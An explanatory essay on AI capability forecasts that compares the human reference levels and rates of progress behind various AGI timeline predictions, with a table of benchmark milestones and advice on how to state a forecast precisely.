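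The AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, compares AI with the best people in one profession. AI reaches its "superhuman AI researcher" milestone when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast that this would probably happen in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

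Patel (2026) uses nearly the same two levels in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, possibly as early as 2027.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has the latest forecast of the group, with a median of 2040 for full automation (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil had already used a demanding standard on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025, expecting the full automation of remote work to take about 30 years and specifying that this meant "literally everything" people can do remotely, not just most of it.

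### Disagreeing about the level or about the speed

If any system that reaches one level must also have reached another, no forecaster should expect the harder level first. So when one forecaster gives the harder level an earlier date than another gives the easier one, they must disagree about how fast AI will progress. The AI Futures Project and LEAP disagree in this way. The project thinks a system better than top experts at virtually all tasks could well exist before 2028. Such a system would also meet LEAP's definition if it were cheap enough, yet LEAP's median date for that lower level is 2050. If both used the same level, their dates would be even further apart.

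Forecasts with similar dates can also be for different levels of ability. Legg's 65% for minimal AGI before 2028 looks close to the AI Futures Project's 35% to 65%, but Legg was forecasting a system that can do what most people can, while the project was forecasting one that outperforms the best experts. Legg and Hassabis seem to agree that AGI is a few years away, but Hassabis describes full AGI, which Legg expected three to six years after minimal AGI. If minimal AGI arrives around the end of 2027, Legg's date for full AGI is between 2030 and 2033. Legg gave that interval in an earlier interview and may have shortened it since.

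In some discussions, forecasters agree on a level of AI capability in advance and debate only how soon AI will reach it. In *AI Timelines*, a written discussion from when Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project still worked at OpenAI, three forecasters estimated when AI could automate 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were 4 years for Kokotajlo, 13 for Ajeya Cotra and 40 for Erdil. When Kokotajlo and Erdil spoke with Patel in November 2026, Kokotajlo gave a better than even chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Erdil gave about 20%. They differ mainly on whether AI that improves AI software could set off a long feedback loop without more computing power.

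Erdil's estimates have fallen from 40 years to about 30 and then to 14. The estimates are for levels that are at least roughly comparable, so most of the drop probably comes from Erdil expecting faster progress.

Recent results mostly favour those who expected fast progress. The 2023 survey forecast that AI would take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, but it took three. LEAP's median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming benchmark, to reach 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's problems soon after LEAP's survey closed.

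Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had also underestimated it. Company leaders had slightly overestimated it, and events they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. These results make LEAP's forecast of 2050 look late, but most of the evidence comes from mathematics and programming, and the panel's definition covers nearly all office work.

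### Distance divided by rate

For a forecaster who expects steady progress, the time between two dates follows from a simple rule:

gap between dates = distance between reference points / rate of progress

In chess the distance is a number of rating points, and on METR's scale it is a number of doublings of task length. Faster progress shortens the time needed to cover any such distance.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) uses the same arithmetic to forecast when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that a leading company would keep over its human software engineers if it had to choose. The forecast is based on uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI. Kokotajlo estimated uplift at 2 in August 2026, with (uplift − 1) doubling every five months, and thought an automated coder would mean an uplift of 20. For (uplift − 1) to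 grow from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

The project's full model sets the required uplift at 32 instead of 20, which adds only three and a half months to the forecast. The starting value matters much more. A METR study earlier in 2026 estimated uplift at 1.04 to 1.2, probably an underestimate, while Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4. Starting from 4 instead of 1.2 brings the date forward by about 20 months. In this case, knowing how much AI helps people today would improve the forecast more than agreeing on the exact level to reach.

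The rule fails if the rate changes between the two dates. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimated that horizons were doubling every 3.5 months and guessed that they would return to the old pace of doubling every seven months in 2026 or 2027. Two reference points that differ by a factor of ten would be reached 12 months apart at the faster pace and 23 months apart at the slower one. A forecaster who expects the rate to change has to calculate the time spent at each rate and add the results.

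The possibility that progress speeds up matters more in the current debate. As an example of what the feedback loop might do, Erdil mentioned ten years of progress in six months, which is 20 times the normal rate. At that rate, Legg's three to six years between minimal and full AGI would shrink to about two to four months. People who expect such a loop therefore have little reason to care which human level a forecast names. If they are wrong, the choice could change the forecast date by years or decades.

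The rule also fails when the level is not on the scale that researchers measure. Lifland and colleagues turned to uplift partly because they could not say what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Hassabis's test has the same problem, because nobody knows what ECI score a model would need to derive general relativity, and until a model succeeds, the test gives no partial results to extrapolate. Full automation of labour includes plumbing and surgery, which a chart based on software tasks does not cover.

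The table collects dates for some of the reference points above. Where models have already passed one, it gives the date when they did.

| Reference point | Measure | Apparent shape | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's science experts | GPQA Diamond, accuracy | Steep, then flat | September 2024 |
| The benchmark makers' experts | GPQA Diamond, accuracy | Steep, then flat | By August 2025 |
| Superforecasters | ForecastBench, Brier score | Roughly straight | July 2026 |
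| Typical successful player | ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup | Sudden leap, then flat | September 2026 |
| METR's baseliners, counting failures | Human-relative horizon | Hyperbolic | September 2026 |
| METR's baseliners, work-month | Time horizon | Exponential | Mid-2027 |
| Expert ten times as fast, work-month | Time horizon | Exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Top performer on technical tests | Common scale of ability | Straight | October 2027 |
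| Epoch AI's employees | Share of work accepted | Flat at zero | None |
| Whole human record | Famous problems solved | Zero, then a leap | 2026, with no earlier trend |

The two work-month rows differ only in whose month of work they use. Epoch AI's row has no date because a series of zeros gives no trend to extrapolate, but success could still be close, as it was for the famous problems.

### Levels that move

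Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox*, an essay from when GPT-4 was new, defends some of the often-criticized redefinitions of intelligence that follow when a machine passes a test. It argues that certain problems become apparent only gradually. Engineers had to teach cars to stay in their lane before they could find out how the cars handle fire hoses or wet concrete. Chess programs showed that a machine can play chess well without general intelligence, which people had once assumed it would need. Changing the definition after such a result corrects a mistake about what the test measured.

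The argument's weakness is that a determined sceptic could use it to dismiss every success. It is easier to defend when the critic says in advance what is still missing. The essay did so by pointing out that models had passed only short tests that need no context. It also expressed doubt that making the models larger would lead to anything like AGI. Models can now complete software tasks that take people about a week, so the objection about short tests is much weaker.

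*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) takes the opposite view, that the standard for AGI is fairly fixed, because AGI is defined by what people can do and the list of things only people can do is getting shorter. It reports that the median Metaculus forecast for general AI moved from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025. The date should not have moved 22 years earlier if the definition had been getting stricter as fast as models improved. However, "what people can do" is a fixed standard only if the definition specifies which people.

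Forecasters may also lower the level a milestone requires. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The update assumed faster progress, but it also cut the required 80% time horizon from three years to one. At a steady four months per doubling, the lower requirement alone would bring the date forward by about six months, roughly a third of the change. The revision may well have been right, but a reader who saw only the two dates would attribute the whole change to faster progress.

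Sometimes the human level in a forecast changes when other people repeat it. In 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Patel that the answer "depends on the thresholds". According to a comment on *The case for AGI by 2030* that quotes the interview, Amodei said that within two or three years a model might seem like a generally well-educated person in a conversation of about an hour. Second Thoughts shortened this to "human-level AI" in two or three years. Models probably met the original description on time, but anyone who judges the short version by Legg's or Hassabis's definition will conclude that the forecast failed.

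Others don't specify a human level. In September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test.

People's own performance is changing too, because they use AI. METR tried to measure how much AI speeds up programmers by comparing tasks done with and without it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says this design is now unreliable, because some developers refused to take part or held back tasks that they expected AI to speed up. The developers and tasks that remain are probably those that AI helps least. Other developers run several agents at once, so the time they spend on one task no longer measures their output. It will also become harder to find typical professionals for a baseline without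 AI.

If the reference point is people who use AI, it rises as models improve. Suppose a model is four doublings short of a professional and doubles its performance every four months. It catches up in 16 months if the professional's performance stays the same. If AI tools also double the professional's performance every eight months, catching up takes 32 months, and if both improve at the same rate, the model never catches up. A person who can submit the model's answer unchanged should rarely do worse than the model, except by wrongly overruling it. Models may therefore outperform people with AI only when human involvement does more harm than good.

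The AI Futures Project avoids this by specifying that the best researchers work without AI. The 2023 survey compared "unaided machines" with "human workers" but left respondents to decide whether those workers could use AI.

### What to settle before making a forecast

A useful forecast should first specify which people it compares with AI, and whether they may use AI themselves. "Experts" could mean everyone with a licence, people with ten years' practice or the best person in the field. LEAP's definition is better than most because it specifies the top 10%, though it doesn't cover how to identify them in law or marketing.

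The forecast should then say how researchers tested those people, or how they will. The time allowed, the pay, the number of attempts and the handling of results from people who gave up have each changed a human baseline substantially. If no human results exist yet, the forecaster can name a study that will collect them, or describe one in enough detail for someone else to run it.

Finally, the forecaster has to say what counts as passing. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts "AGI 2027" without defining it, as Lee notes. Yet the report sensibly scores its other predictions by the rule that a prediction with several conditions comes true only if all of them are met. By that rule, Benaich counted two of the previous year's ten predictions as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong.

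A forecast's number can also be misread. LEAP's report originally gave 23% as the experts' probability of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. According to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, the experts had actually estimated what share of the panel would later say the rapid scenario fitted best, and the institute corrected the report.

A complete forecast might give a 50% chance that, by the end of 2028, a public AI system will at least match accountants with ten years' experience on 100 new assignments. Both sides would get one attempt and the same documents, the accountants would work without AI, and other accountants would judge the results blind. The system would pass if it won at least 50% of the comparisons, counting each tie as half a win, and cost no more than the accountants. Someone who thinks 2028 is too early could then dispute the date without first asking what the forecast meant.
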